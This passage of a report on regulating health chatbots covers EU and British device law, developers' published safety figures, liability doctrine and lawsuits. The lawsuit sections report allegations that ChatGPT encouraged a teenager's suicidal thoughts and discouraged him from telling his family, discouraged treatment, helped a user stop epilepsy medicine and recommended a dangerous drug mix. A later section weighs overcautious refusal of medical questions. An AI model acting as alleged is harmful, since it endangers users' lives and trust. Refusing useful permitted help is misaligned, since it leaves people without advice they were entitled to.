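| No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | Everyone | Since February 2025 |
| Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model | The model's developer | Since August 2025 |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | The chatbot's developer | Since August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including emergency patient triage | Mainly the system's developer | December 2027 instead of August 2026 |
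| High-risk duties for devices that need a notified body | Mainly the device's manufacturer | August 2028 instead of August 2027 |

A foundation model's developer must already give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations, which helps medical developers. Unlike the FDA's proposed master files, this documentation is compulsory and goes to the device company. But the duty is general and doesn't require data on specific medical errors.

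It is unclear whether "emergency patient triage" includes a chatbot that people use at home. If it does, a symptom chatbot could be high-risk even without a notified body's involvement. The act requires developers of general-purpose chatbots to inform users that they are interacting with AI, but it doesn't require the chatbots to pass a medical test.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed further changes to device law. Medical devices would no longer fall directly under the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and the Commission could add similar requirements through device law instead. Some software would move to a lower risk class, certificates would no longer expire automatically after five years, and a manufacturer could agree planned changes with its notified body in advance. These proposals need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

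Agreeing on changes in advance would suit chatbots because their models change often. Removing the AI Act's requirements before equivalent ones exist would be a mistake, because device law has much less detail about training data and logs. Lower risk classes could also recreate Britain's problem if they let developers declare their own symptom chatbots Class I.

### Tools that have been through certification

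Prof. Valmed, a German company's assistant for clinicians, obtained a Class IIb certificate under the EU regulation in early 2025. Its developer says it was the first language-model tool of its kind to do so. It searches a library of checked medical documents and gives answers with references. Its certification shows that a notified body can accept a language model in a product with a stated purpose and controlled sources.

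Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence behind that decision. The EU requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices, so the developer of a Class IIb chatbot can keep its error rates private. A hospital should ask to see the clinical evaluation before buying a chatbot, and patients would benefit if the EU extended the summary requirement to all chatbots that need a notified body.

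More evidence is public for Limbic Access, which obtained Class IIa certification in Britain. The chatbot helps people refer themselves to NHS talking therapy. In a 2024 Nature Medicine study of about 129,400 patients, referrals rose by 15% at services that used the chatbot and by 6% at similar services that did not. This is useful evidence that the chatbot improves access to care. But the researchers did not assign services at random, and the increase in referrals doesn't measure how often the chatbot missed a patient at risk of suicide.

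### One symptom chatbot in both systems

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a rented foundation model. Adults describe their symptoms, and the chatbot advises them to look after themselves, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The company avoids claiming that the chatbot diagnoses anything.

| | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a device? | Yes | Yes |
| Likely class | I | IIb |
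| Who reads the evidence before release? | The company | A notified body |
| Who decides whether there is enough? | The company | The notified body, after the company justifies the amount |
| Reports after release | Serious incidents | Serious incidents and a yearly safety report |

The file should be similar in Britain and the EU. It needs a risk analysis with an entry for chest pain, test results for each serious hazard on reworded and repeated cases, proof that the safeguards work, and a plan for monitoring after release. It should also contain a study in which ordinary people use the chatbot and then decide what to do. In the EU, a notified body can refuse the certificate if that study is missing. A British company that leaves it out may hear no objection until the MHRA asks for the file, perhaps after someone has been hurt. An NHS hospital could ask earlier, because it can demand a safety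 case under DCB0129 before it buys.

If the supplier then replaces the foundation model, the British company reruns its tests, updates its own file and can release the new version the same week. The EU company has to tell its notified body about a significant change and wait for approval. The wait protects users if the new model is worse at recognising heart attacks, but delays the improvement if it is better.

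## How independent testers, courts and the public judge developers

Regulators can demand a developer's test results, but patients and independent researchers usually see only what the company publishes and how its chatbot answers when they try it. Courts can force a company to disclose much more, but normally only after someone has been hurt.

### What developers publish and withhold

OpenAI has published more about health than most of its rivals. Anyone can download HealthBench's cases and rubrics, run them on OpenAI's models and compare the results with the company's own. In October 2025, OpenAI also reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. A new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test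 conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

Anthropic published similar tests in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations. If Anthropic had reported only the single-message results, readers would not have known that the failure rate was ten times as high in longer conversations. Both companies have since replaced these models.

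Google has published detailed studies with real patients in its papers on AMIE and the chatbot for Fitbit users. However, both were research systems, and someone who asks the Gemini app about chest pain is using a different product.

None of the three companies appears to publish a count of confirmed injuries from its released chatbot, the real conversations in which it failed, or its rate of missed emergencies by age, race or language. They have some good reasons for withholding details, since transcripts contain private medical information and a published test case can end up in the next model's training data. But a company could publish totals without revealing any conversation or test case. It could report, for example, that its chatbot missed 12 of 3,000 test emergencies and that nine of the 12 patients were women.

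Injury counts are hard to compare fairly. A developer that contacts users after worrying conversations will learn of more injuries than one that waits for complaints, so the more careful developer could easily report the larger number. Developers should explain how they looked for injuries whenever they publish a count.

### What outside testers can establish

Outside testers can prove that a failure exists, as the Mount Sinai team did with ChatGPT Health and worsening asthma, but they can't find out how many people it affects. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million health conversations a day and gives wrong advice in 10% of tests in which a heart attack begins as an aching jaw. If one conversation in 1,000 involves such a heart attack, 1,000 people a day get the wrong advice. If it is one in 100,000, ten do. The developer could search its logs to see which figure is closer, but the testers can't.

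Without version records, testers also can't tell whether a repair worked. If a chatbot fails a test in March and passes it in May, the developer may have fixed the fault or switched to a new foundation model. Or the tester may have been given a different version by chance, because companies often try out several at once. A developer could solve this problem cheaply by showing a version number with each answer and keeping old versions available to researchers.

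Courts can order companies to hand over chat logs. In January 2026, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs in a copyright case 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, according to Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that is suing OpenAI over a teenager's death. If one in 100,000 of those conversations contained a dangerous medical answer, the sample would include about 200. But the plaintiffs wanted the logs as evidence about copyright, and anonymised conversations don't show what happened to the users afterwards.

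### ECRI's top hazard for 2026

ECRI, an independent American patient safety organisation, publishes an annual list of the ten most significant health technology hazards. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks chatbot misuse first for 2026. RISE's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards* attributes this mainly to rapid adoption, a lack of regulatory oversight, and growing evidence that chatbots can give unsafe or misleading advice.

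ECRI bases its list on member surveys, published research, laboratory tests and incident investigations, according to Blum in *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard*. ECRI also tested some chatbots itself, and one approved an unsafe placement for a surgical electrode that could burn a patient (Fierce Healthcare, *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*). It deliberately tested only general-purpose chatbots, leaving out ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence (Betsy Lehman Center, *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*), so its tests are not evidence about dedicated health products.

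The ranking reflects expert judgement about what deserves attention, and does not show that chatbots have injured more patients than the other hazards on the list, such as substandard medical products or missed recalls of diabetes devices. The word "misuse" is questionable, since developers now invite people to ask about their health. ECRI advises users to check a chatbot's information with a knowledgeable source, and hospitals to train clinicians and audit their AI tools. This is good advice for a hospital, but many people ask a chatbot because they have no knowledgeable source to consult.

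### How a court examines effort

In a negligence case, the jury has to consider what the company knew, or should have known, when it released the version that the injured person used. During discovery, before an American trial, each side must give the other relevant documents. The plaintiff can ask for test results, complaints, staff messages and the hazard log. A log entry that records a fault, a repair and a successful retest is strong evidence of care, while one that records a serious fault and no action would be very damaging.

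The plaintiff also has to identify a precaution the developer could reasonably have taken. If the chatbot missed a heart attack, the precaution might be a rule that it asks about breathlessness before suggesting indigestion. If a competitor's chatbot already did this, the developer could hardly argue that it was impractical. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove earlier negligence, because that would discourage repairs. But plaintiffs can use it to show that the precaution was feasible if the developer denies this. In California, they can also use later repairs to support a claim of strict product liability.

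A court will then look at what the company told users. A notice to check important information helps the developer somewhat, but advertising the chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice can undermine that notice. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a warning as a poor substitute for a safer design that the company could reasonably have adopted.

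Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The plaintiff must usually show that proper advice would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose that 5 of every 100 people with a certain illness die if they get prompt treatment, and 20 die if a chatbot persuades them to wait. The delay caused 15 of those 20 deaths, so each family can argue that the advice was 75% likely to be responsible. If only 9 die after waiting, every family could lose even though the delay caused 4 of the 9 deaths, because the likelihood in each case is only 44%. Some states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival in medical cases, but California's courts have generally refused it.

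Plaintiffs can also sue under strict product liability, where a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California plaintiffs who show that a product's design caused their injury can require the company to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer could try to prove this with good trial results, but would struggle to do so with benchmark scores alone.

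Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. A federal judge in Florida faced the question before *Raine v. OpenAI*, although the law firm Tyson & Mendes describes *Raine* as apparently the first case to test it for generative AI. The earlier suit, over a 14-year-old's suicide, was against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's free speech defence at that stage. Character.AI settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether it was at fault.

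### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* contains seven claims, including negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family. Fortune (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. The Raines also allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and could have used something similar for self-harm. If proved, the detection would help to show that OpenAI knew of the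 danger, and the existing technology would help to show that a precaution was feasible.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing, the company said that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18.

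OpenAI could cite the 100 referrals as evidence that a safeguard was working, while the plaintiffs could cite them as evidence that the system detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation. On the day it was sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A jury would want to know when the company first learned this and what it did about it. The case is still pending, and no court has found OpenAI at fault.

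In another case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself claims that ChatGPT drove him to it. OpenAI asked a federal court to pause the suit while a related state case went ahead, but the judge refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was procedural and is not evidence that OpenAI was responsible.

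### Lawsuits over medical advice

Several newer suits concern ordinary medical questions. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. Because he survived, Winters can testify about how the advice affected him, but he would still have to show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the emergency.

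In October, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* reports that she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero, and that no court has tested whether this contributed to her death. Stopping epilepsy drugs is known to be dangerous, which could make this harm easier to foresee than many others. The cause of death may be disputed, because people with epilepsy can also die suddenly while taking their medicine.

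Tech Justice Law, a group that represents families suing OpenAI, says a young man named Sam died from combining alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a herbal drug. It alleges that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous mixture of drugs, did not recognise signs that he was dying and never told him to get medical help. It also alleges that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for medical triage and released it without robust safety testing. If the case reaches discovery, OpenAI may have to show what testing it did.

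Both Winters and the Wans argue that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. A New York case, *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), suggests how far that argument might take them. A patient said a chiropractor with no medical licence had paralysed her. The state's highest court held that the missing licence did not itself prove negligence, but that the chiropractor had to meet the standard of a licensed practitioner. New York later changed the first rule by statute, and California courts need not follow either. But if a court did apply a doctor's standard to a chatbot, the developer would have to show more than that it had tested as much as other software companies.

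### Consumer-protection suits

State attorneys general can sue a company for misleading the public. They usually don't have to show that the product injured a particular person, which avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. The evidence mostly concerns whether the company's statements matched what it knew.

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of claiming ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot does these things. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls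 and protections for teenagers. This reply is relevant to much of the states' case but doesn't answer the allegation about medical advice to adults.

Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. Florida wants damages that could reach billions of dollars and a court order to change how ChatGPT interacts with young users, according to Wisner Baum, a plaintiffs' law firm. These suits are at an early stage, and their claims are still allegations. But companies have reason to take them seriously, because Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

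In 2024, Texas investigated Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patient records for hospitals. The company had advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000, which Texas alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain to customers how it defines and calculates such figures. By the $3/n$ rule, a company would need about 300,000 independent outputs without a severe hallucination to support the advertised rate.

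These suits may lead companies to publish less. Opponents can quote the error rates a developer reports, while vague statements about "supporting" care are harder to disprove. Attorneys general could reduce this risk by concentrating on false or unsupported claims and counting honest reports of failures in a company's favour.

### What people in Britain ask for

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare gathered opinions in several ways before it made its recommendations, and the UK government published a summary of the results. The Commission's call for evidence, an online questionnaire that anyone could fill in, received 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. The summary gives these opinions of the current rules:

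| Respondents | Somewhat or too loose | Somewhat or too restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | 77% | Not given |
| Healthcare professionals | 52% | 37% |
| Healthcare providers | 38% | 48% |
| Industry | Not given | 65% |

These people chose to respond, and those with strong opinions or a financial interest are more likely to do so. The 77% is therefore not an estimate of what the British public thinks. The table is better evidence that patients and companies disagree, although the size of the disagreement could be different among people who did not respond.

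Representative surveys are a better guide to public opinion. The Health Foundation, a British charity, analysed a survey of 2,214 adults that Ipsos carried out in December 2025. Ipsos recruited its panel from randomly selected addresses and weighted the answers to match the population. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points. People were most willing to accept AI for administrative tasks and least willing to accept it for triage and deciding who gets care first. Acceptance fell for every use when nobody would oversee the AI.

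Many respondents thought AI should be at least as safe as the best healthcare professionals, and a minority thought it would never be safe enough. The FDA has suggested a much lower standard, the median clinician, as one possible comparison. Many people already used consumer chatbots for health advice but trusted them less than traditional sources. They trusted AI considerably more when it came through the NHS or a health professional.

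An annual survey of 8,000 people found similar priorities, with respondents consistently preferring safety, evidence and human checks to speed or convenience. Both surveys mostly concerned AI in the NHS, so they are weaker evidence about how people want governments to regulate the chatbots on their phones. People's answers to general questions about safety can also differ from what they want when they need advice at night.

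The Health Foundation brought together 75 people in three places in England and Wales for a series of three workshops, to learn what people think after hearing the arguments, which surveys can't show. The participants heard from experts and discussed real uses of AI. They favoured stricter checks for riskier tools, easier routes for low-risk ones, and continuous monitoring after release. These preferences are close to what many safety engineers recommend, and they suggest that the public doesn't simply want as many rules as possible.

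National Voices, a coalition of health charities, also held workshops with 26 people from groups that researchers often overlook. People with learning disabilities wanted clear limits on AI in high-stakes decisions. Unpaid carers wanted a way to stop a system that causes harm. All the groups wanted to be able to speak to a person. Twenty-six people are far too few to estimate how common these opinions are, but the participants can identify needs that a large survey would miss.

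Both clinicians and companies worried about who would pay for mistakes. At a meeting of eight organisations, mostly AI companies, participants feared that health professionals could become "liability sinks", taking the blame for errors they had little power to prevent. Lawyers, regulators and others at a separate meeting noted that patients may not know when AI has influenced their care, which makes it hard to seek compensation.

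### What Americans ask for

American surveys also show support for regulation, although many of them ask about AI in general. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 58% of adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Both surveys used randomly recruited panels, so their results are reasonable estimates of national opinion at the time.

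The public holds these opinions while also using chatbots heavily for health advice. People can value a product and still want someone independent to check it. But this heavy use suggests that a rule making chatbots refuse most medical questions would be less popular than general support for regulation implies.

### Known failures and lack of access to care

Many people consider harm from a known failure inexcusable because the developer could have acted and earned money from the product, while the person who was hurt had no way to inspect it. On this view, a company can't excuse a preventable death by pointing to the people it has helped. A manufacturer that left a known fault in a ventilator would still be blamed for a death, even if the ventilator had kept other patients alive.

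Others argue that withholding useful advice also harms people, and that these victims are harder to see. Suppose a woman with a worsening infection can't get an appointment for two weeks, and a cautious chatbot tells her only to see a doctor. She may wait at home until she is dangerously ill, but nobody will sue the developer over that answer. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that about seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours. It also counted nearly 600,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States that are far from a hospital. These figures show that people want advice when care is hard to reach, but not that the advice was right or that the users had no alternative, such as a nurse on a telephone line.

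Helping people who have no doctor is a weak defence for a chatbot's failure if the developer could fix it without removing useful answers. For example, a chatbot can ask about breathlessness before it suggests indigestion and still help those people. The good it does elsewhere doesn't excuse leaving the question out, because users could have had the same help without the danger.

The argument is much stronger when the developer can fix the problem only by making the chatbot refuse to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot persuades 200 people with emergencies to go to hospital when they would have stayed at home, and persuades five to stay at home when they would have gone. Refusing to discuss symptoms would protect the five but leave the 200 at home. A developer that relies on this argument needs evidence that its chatbot provides this benefit. The Oxford study found no such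 benefit with older models, so a developer that believes newer ones do better should have to show it.

Errors are also more dangerous for people with poor access to care, because they may have no regular doctor who might correct a chatbot's advice at the next appointment. The carers in the National Voices workshops warned of a two-tier system and wanted alternatives for people with complex needs or limited access to technology. Even a chatbot that is better than no care could make that problem worse if health services used it as a reason not to provide other care.

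A society could also keep a useful product available and pay the people it injures. The United States has done this for vaccines since 1988 through a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that can compensate people without proof that the manufacturer was negligent. A similar fund for medical chatbots would spare families a long lawsuit about what the developer knew. But a family would first have to find the conversation in which the chatbot gave the advice, whereas clinics record who received which vaccine and when.
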